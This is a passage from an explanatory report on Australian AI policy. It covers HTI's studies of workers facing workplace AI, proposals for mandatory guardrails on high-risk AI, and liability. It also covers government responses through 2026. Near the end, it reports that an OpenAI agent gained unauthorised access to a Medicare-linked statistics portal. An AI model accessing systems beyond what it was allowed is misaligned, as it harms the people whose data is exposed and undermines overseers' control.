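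Robodebt had made the 28 federal public servants wary from the start, and they generally thought the government was right to move slowly. One was happy for a chatbot to issue linking codes for online accounts but wanted a person to handle anything that affected someone's payments or livelihood. Public servants also had to calm callers whom chatbots and phone systems had misdirected. One said nobody knew how to calculate a customer's payment by hand any more.

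The 25 retail workers worried most about losing their jobs. They said self-checkouts had turned them from customer service staff into something like security guards, and that customers took out their anger on them when the machines failed. Some had seen faulty software set implausible sales targets. Yet most were willing to accept facial recognition to identify thieves and abusive customers, which lends some support to Bunnings' argument about staff safety. One worker warned that customers who feel watched can become more aggressive.

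All three groups complained about how their employers introduced new systems. Workers heard about them through orders or rumours, and training often meant clicking through an online module. Several public servants said managers asked for their opinion after making the decision.

These accounts are useful because they are specific, and a survey of executives would have missed most of them. But they can't show how common these experiences are, because the sample was small, covered three occupations and wasn't random. Essential also chose people for the final discussions because their insights were "particularly interesting". HTI's headline claim that "Australian workers" are invisible bystanders therefore goes further than its evidence.

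The research may also have influenced the opinions it measured, because participants became more concerned about AI after Essential gave them definitions, examples and scenarios. This may be because they were better informed, but different examples might have worried them less. Many also counted barcode scanners, Excel or video calls as AI, so some of their complaints are about workplace technology in general.

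In March 2025 HTI combined its research on workers with research on consumers. HTI's *Australian consumers and workers have clear expectations around AI use* (2025) reports that most people did not trust organisations to meet their expectations about AI.

### From bystanders to participants

HTI followed up in June 2025 with *From Invisible to Involved*, a guide to engaging workers at every stage of adopting AI. The workers in the Human Technology Institute's earlier study had already suggested what this could mean in practice:

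- Before a purchase, managers would ask staff what problems they need to solve and let them raise concerns.
- During development, people who do the job would join the project team and test the system in real conditions.
- At launch, training would cover how the system reaches its results as well as which buttons to press, and an expert would be on site for a while to answer questions.
- After an agreed period, managers and staff would review whether the system works as intended. Staff would also have a way to report bad outputs and the power to override them.

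### Does consulting workers improve the results?

HTI predicted in *Invisible Bystanders* that engaging workers in this way on a large scale would have a "material impact" on the quality of workplace AI, but the study didn't measure this. Participants were convinced that early consultation would produce better outcomes, though having just spent two weeks being asked for their views may have influenced them.

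The faults they described are the better argument. A trial with neonatal nurses would probably have exposed the face-matching problem before the system reached the ward. In a small example from governance, the AICD and HTI describe how Atlassian shortened its technology review form after getting staff feedback and looking at how people were completing it. The company found that staff were more likely to fill in a simpler form accurately. This is Atlassian's own experience, and it concerns a form rather than an AI system.

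The figures on investment returns don't settle the question either. The 2026 directors' guide quotes several, with very different messages:

| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| 80% of organisations see no tangible effect on profit from generative AI | McKinsey, a consultancy |
| 95% of AI pilots fail | *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report labelled version 0.1 |
| 64% of organisations report real business value, and 82% of "AI leaders" | KPMG, which is also HTI's advisory partner |
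| 61% of Australian companies report better efficiency | Deloitte, a consultancy |

These numbers can all be roughly right, because a company may save time without increasing its profit. But three of the four come from firms that sell advice on AI, and they depend heavily on what business leaders say about their own projects. More importantly, none of them measures the difference between companies that consulted their workers and companies that didn't. A hospital group could make this comparison fairly cheaply by introducing the same tool on several wards, involving nurses in the design on only some of them, and counting false alarms and overrides afterwards.

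The claim is plausible but unproven. Workers suffer much of the harm when a system goes wrong, which is a reason to consult them even if productivity stays the same.

### Guidance or enforceable rights

Employers can ignore HTI's guides without penalty, and unions want firmer rules. One retail interviewee in *Invisible Bystanders* said their union had pushed for a right to inspect the algorithms that allocate work. Unions can already inspect wage records to check that a company pays people properly, and the interviewee wanted a similar power to check that software allocates work safely and without discrimination.

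HTI's list of policies to explore included industry councils where workers would negotiate over AI, a duty on employers to take all reasonable steps to avoid harm, and staffing guarantees such as nurse-to-patient ratios.

Existing law partly covers this by requiring employers to consult staff about major workplace changes. But the standard award clause applies only once the employer has made a "definite decision" to go ahead. A company can therefore obey the law without consulting staff before it decides, which is what the public servants complained about.

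A right to inspect algorithms has practical problems. Many employers buy their software and couldn't explain how it works, and a union official would learn very little from examining the inside of a large AI model. Inspecting the results, such as who got which shifts and what targets they had to meet, would be more useful. Some interviewees also suggested testing outputs. Any duty to consult also needs a threshold, because vendors now add AI to ordinary software all the time and consulting on every update would be excessive.

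With those limits, the unions have the better argument wherever the interests of employers and workers diverge. False alarms harm a hospital as well as its nurses, so good advice may be enough to fix them. But interests diverge over surveillance. Most participants were deeply uncomfortable with being watched at work, and few trusted employers to use the data for workers' benefit. One nurse thought a hospital would use the data mainly to find ways to cut nurse numbers. Public servants had similar suspicions about software that tracks keyboard and mouse activity to remind them to take screen breaks.

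HTI's 2024 list included limits on how and why employers can keep workers under ongoing surveillance, and it has since called for a law against harmful workplace surveillance. Participants suggested that employers should collect only the data they need and use it only for the purpose they collected it for, which would provide much of this protection. For example, software could remind people to take screen breaks, but a manager couldn't use its records in a performance review.

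In 2026 the New South Wales parliament created a duty to protect workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, from health and safety risks that arise when a digital system allocates their work. An employer whose rostering app gives people dangerous shifts may now be breaching that duty.

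## Mandatory rules for high-risk AI

HTI set out its first general plan for AI regulation in August 2023, in response to a federal discussion paper. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) proposed that technology-neutral law remain the default. The government would first work out how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps with general law and fix weak enforcement. It would write rules for a particular technology only where general law was inadequate.

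They still wanted an Australian AI Act, but a fairly modest one. They advised against copying the European Union's AI Act, though they thought Australians should get equivalent protection. The Australian Act would define key terms, create an independent AI Commissioner to advise government and business, and let a minister make more detailed rules. One set of rules would be an "assurance framework" for companies to assess their AI projects and show outsiders that they are managing the risks. New South Wales already had such a framework for its own agencies, with outside scrutiny of AI projects worth more than $5 million.

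The three authors acknowledged that two of them had been responsible for a nearly identical proposal for a commissioner in 2021, while at the Australian Human Rights Commission. They also suggested that HTI could review which earlier reform proposals the government had neglected.

### The Proposals Paper

In September 2024 the government published its Proposals Paper and gave the public four weeks to respond. "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that," Ed Husic said in the announcement by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024). The paper's ten mandatory guardrails would require developers and deployers of high-risk AI to:

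1. publish an accountability process, covering governance, staff capability and legal compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test systems before use and monitor them afterwards
5. give humans meaningful oversight
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
7. let affected people challenge the use of AI or its results
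8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. complete conformity assessments, which certify that they comply with the other guardrails.

The paper's draft principles for identifying high-risk AI covered harm to human rights, harm to health or safety, legal or similarly significant effects on a person, harm to groups, and harm to the economy, society, environment or rule of law. An assessor would also consider how severe and widespread the harm could be.

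There were three options for putting the guardrails into law. Option 1 would add them to existing laws, one area at a time. Option 2 would create a framework act with common definitions and duties, which other laws would put into effect. Option 3 would create a single AI Act with its own enforceable duties.

In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, their submission of 4 October 2024, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) took no view on the government's overall mix of general and AI-specific law. They assumed the government intended to legislate and advised it how. They accepted either Option 2 or Option 3, provided the legislation was well drafted. Santow, a co-author, was also on the government's expert group on high-risk AI.

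### What counts as high risk

"Risk of harm" has no settled legal meaning, so HTI proposed basing its definition on international human rights law. A 2011 federal act already lists the rights that Australia recognises, and courts have spent decades interpreting them. Human rights law also has a method for weighing competing interests, which involves checking whether a restriction has a legitimate purpose, whether it is likely to achieve that purpose, and whether something less intrusive would work. The tribunal asked similar questions about Bunnings' cameras. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, and HTI wanted the definition to reflect that.

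HTI would then use a matrix, in which an assessor weighs several factors. A list of high-risk activities would be simpler but can give silly results. Farthing and colleagues imagine an AI tool that manages stationery in a hospital. A list that covered all of healthcare would make the tool high risk, although it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A supermarket tool that secretly matched shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might be left off the list, because supermarkets seem fairly harmless.

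Here is how HTI's eight factors might apply to the invented retailer's software for ranking job applicants:

- **Context.** Employment is one of the contexts that HTI agrees usually suggest high risk.
- **Human rights.** Software that learned from biased hiring decisions threatens the right to equality.
- **Health, safety and money.** The physical danger is slight, but a rejected applicant may lose income.
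- **Legal or similar effects.** Losing a chance at a job is a significant effect, and HTI gives online recruitment as an example.
- **Groups.** The software could repeatedly mark down people with disabilities.
- **Society.** One retailer has little effect on the whole economy, but a vendor that sold the same software to most large employers might.
- **Public benefit.** Faster hiring mainly helps the retailer. Software that demonstrably reduced bias would have a better claim here.
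- **Severity, extent and likelihood.** These depend on the test results, the number of applicants, and whether recruiters really check the rankings.

The software would almost certainly be high risk. If the retailer used AI only to schedule interviews, the context would be the same but most of the other factors would point to low risk. The matrix seems to classify both cases correctly.

HTI's test would be less reliable for borderline cases. HTI gives no weights for the factors and no rule for combining them, so two careful assessors could disagree. HTI also counts human oversight as lowering the risk. A company could therefore promise oversight, conclude that its system isn't high risk, and escape the guardrail that requires oversight. It would be better to rate the system as if it had no safeguards, then ask whether its safeguards are good enough.

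Counting public benefits has a similar problem. Benefits should affect whether a risky system is allowed, but they shouldn't exempt it from the guardrails. Hospitals should still have to test a sepsis detector, for example, even though it may save many lives.

### Second opinions, soldiers and bans

Developers and deployers would make the first assessment themselves. HTI wanted them to be able to ask a regulator or other independent body to confirm or change the result. This would help an honest company that was unsure, but a company that preferred not to know could choose not to ask. HTI allowed for compulsory review in some settings, such as weapons. Compulsory review would also be reasonable for hiring, since applicants can rarely tell that anything has gone wrong.

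HTI opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security agencies, whose uses of AI can include intrusive surveillance and lethal weapons. Under its proposal, if an agency thought a duty would endanger an operation, it could apply to an independent authority for an exception, much as police apply for a warrant. If the authority granted one, another body would usually oversee the activity instead.

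HTI cites federal work safety law as a precedent, because it lets the Chief of the Defence Force exempt particular activities from particular duties. This shows that defence can operate under a general safety law with narrow exceptions. But the Chief makes those exemptions with a minister's approval, so the law isn't a precedent for independent review, the more contentious part of HTI's proposal.

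HTI would also let a minister prohibit a technology or declare it high risk if it restricted human rights without justification. Its main example is software that supposedly reads people's emotions or sexual orientation from their faces, when it is used to make significant decisions about them. The minister could do this without a new act of parliament. HTI suggested that its facial recognition proposal could operate alongside the general law.

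### Changes to the guardrails

HTI thought the ten guardrails were concise and reasonably practical, but wanted to clarify the separate duties of developers and deployers. Developers would do the initial testing for the uses they intended, and deployers could rely on the results if they kept to those uses. A retailer that bought hiring software and then used it to choose whom to lay off would have to test it again. Deployers would also have to make reasonable efforts to check that the developer had obtained its data lawfully. HTI cited the case of Clearview AI, in which the regulator held the federal police responsible for their own use of another company's system.

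On the tenth guardrail, HTI objected to letting companies certify themselves. It suggested independent auditors for most high-risk systems and a regulator for the riskiest, but warned that no Australian industry had mature methods for auditing AI. The effectiveness of an audit requirement also depends on the rules about who must have an audit and what they must disclose. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but studies found that companies sidestepped the rules or didn't publish poor results.

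HTI also proposed two new guardrails. One was stakeholder engagement, which was in the government's voluntary AI standard but missing from the mandatory list. HTI would require government bodies to consult the people their high-risk systems affect. It also recommended a consultation duty for private companies, either as a separate guardrail or within the existing ones on risk management and testing, though it acknowledged that good consultation takes time and money. For Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, consultation could cover whether a developer should use their data, languages and cultural knowledge at all. HTI's worker studies suggest that consultation could also help find faults in AI systems, since staff often notice faults that managers miss.

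The other new guardrail was a plan for safe decommissioning. When an organisation retires a system, it needs to delete personal data, including from back-ups, while keeping the records the law requires. It also needs to check whether other systems depend on the old one and give staff and customers reasonable notice. A rejected applicant might want to complain after the retailer has changed vendors, which would be difficult if the old vendor had deleted everything.

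Husic had raised the idea of an AI "kill switch". HTI didn't recommend requiring one, because good testing and oversight should catch most problems before anyone needs an emergency shutdown, but it asked the government to consider the idea further.

### Who would be liable

Developers and deployers would have to take "reasonable steps" to comply with the guardrails. Australian work safety law has a similar test, which starts with what is possible and allows less only where that is reasonable in the circumstances. This gives small firms some leeway, but companies won't know exactly how much is enough until regulators or courts decide some cases.

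HTI then proposed a rebuttable presumption of liability, under which an organisation that uses AI to make a decision would be legally responsible for any unjustified harm unless someone proved otherwise. If the retailer thought its vendor was at fault, it would have to prove it. The applicant wouldn't have to work out which of several companies caused the problem, but she would still have to show that she had suffered a legal wrong.

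HTI proposed a "piggy-back" provision modelled on Victoria's human rights charter. Someone who already had a legal claim could use a breach of the guardrails to support it, but the breach would not create a new right to sue. In HTI's example, a bank rejects a small business using a credit-scoring tool that works well for large companies but badly for small ones. The business is already suing the bank for failing to act with the care of a prudent banker, and could also argue that the bank hadn't properly tested the tool.

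HTI had reservations about letting people sue over a breach alone, because the guardrails mostly regulate process. A company can break one without hurting anybody, or comply with all ten and still cause harm. This is a sensible reason to limit lawsuits, but limiting them leaves the regulator to deal with most breaches. An applicant who can't establish discrimination gets nothing from the piggy-back provision, even if the retailer never tested its software.

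The same point also counts against HTI's suggestion to reduce liability for companies that comply in good faith. If compliance doesn't guarantee safety, an injured person could receive less compensation because the company had followed the right process. Reducing only the regulatory penalties for these companies would encourage compliance without reducing victims' compensation. HTI didn't say which kind of liability it meant, only that any reduction should be "appropriate".

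### A stronger act or no act

The Human Rights Commission preferred Option 3, a dedicated AI Act. The best argument for this option is that the duties would apply across the economy and have their own enforcement from the start. Under Option 1, protection depends on parliament amending many separate laws. Under Option 2, it depends on how other laws put the framework into effect, and a government could pass the framework and then lose interest in implementing it.

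HTI's flexibility therefore had a drawback, though it may have made some legislation more likely. If the government chose Option 3, HTI favoured a law closer to Canada's draft act than to Europe's, because the Canadian draft was simpler. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

Industry and free-market critics thought existing law was mostly sufficient. Their best argument is that if the definition of high risk is vague, cautious companies will pay lawyers to assess harmless tools, and some foreign firms may not offer their products in a market as small as Australia. Davis and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that some multinationals avoid countries with special requirements.

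HTI answered that the guardrails would not cover most everyday uses in small businesses, such as data entry and marketing automation. It also pointed out that Meta let Europeans opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI models, but hadn't offered Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it. This is decent evidence that global companies won't always voluntarily give Australians protections that foreign laws require.

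The critics are right that HTI's matrix would create uncertainty, and official guidance and quick reviews would only partly fix this. Their argument about existing law is less convincing, because duties to test systems and keep records would make discrimination much easier to discover and prove.

### The government changes course

In an August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews of gaps in existing law were complete. It regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade, but this figure doesn't measure how much the guardrails would cost.

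The Commission's sequence is close to the one HTI recommended in 2023, which also included a gap analysis and favoured technology-neutral law. But HTI argued in 2024 that reforming privacy, consumer and other laws separately would not be enough, and that harm would probably spread while the analysis continued. The Commission put more weight on the risk of regulating too early. Neither had a good measure of the harm that waiting would cause, which would require knowing how many people AI harms without their noticing.

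The government's position was closer to the Commission's. Under the December 2025 National AI Plan, existing regulators keep responsibility for AI harms in their own areas, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems, monitor risks and advise regulators. These functions are part of what HTI wanted from an AI Commissioner, but HTI had proposed a body whose independence was protected by statute, and the institute is part of the industry department.

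The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) again promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". It also committed to consultation that gives workers a "meaningful say", though HTI had wanted the law to require consultation.

On 15 July 2026 the government announced binding rules after all, though mostly on subjects other than high-risk AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, which they expected to legislate early in 2027. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their power use when the grid needs it, and use water efficiently. The ministers also promised artists control over whether companies could train AI on their work. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's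 department would coordinate the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

Ministers then listed their consumer safety priorities, including a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, AI safety at work, and a framework for automated decisions by government (Fraser, 2026). Fraser welcomed the renewed energy around AI governance. Several of the priorities overlap with HTI's concerns, and the framework for government decisions could help prevent another Robodebt. But the priorities would proceed as separate reforms, the piecemeal approach HTI had warned against.

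### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". Emails and texts later revealed delays within the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

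On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The rules would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia.

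The plan is quite different from what HTI proposed:

| Issue | HTI's proposals | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI in any industry | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main concern | Harm from a particular use | Safety and security of the most capable models |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors, or a regulator for the riskiest systems | The AI Safety Institute |
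| Incident reports | Not among its 2024 recommendations | Mandatory and rapid |
| Enforcement | A new or existing regulator, with civil penalties | A new regulator with "significant penalties", and possibly new crimes |
| Help for people harmed | Presumption of liability and piggy-back provision | No equivalent among the announced measures |

The retailer would have no new duties under the November plan. If its hiring software ran on a frontier model, the AI Safety Institute might test that model, but a secure model can still rank women below men when sorting résumés. HTI's guardrails would address this bias directly.

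HTI's proposals, however, might have done little about the Medicare breach. In 2024 it had not decided how to regulate general-purpose models, or whether to judge them by their uses or by the computing power used to build them. A matrix based on the context of use is poorly suited to an agent that does something nobody intended. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, has argued that by the time the evidence of frontier risk is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of it. He also said that good policy must deal with everyday harms at the same time. The government has so far promised a dedicated AI regulator only for the frontier.

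The two approaches have some common ground on criminal law. HTI thought criminal penalties were excessive except in very serious cases where a company defied a regulator or court. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" non-compliance, though accepting it doesn't commit the government to creating any offence. The review also suggested an offence for a developer whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the developer had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This goes further than HTI did, but uses the same "reasonable steps" test.

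Staffing may be a more immediate problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test the models and investigate incidents. HTI had raised much the same concern about auditors in 2024, and frontier models are much harder to test than hiring software.
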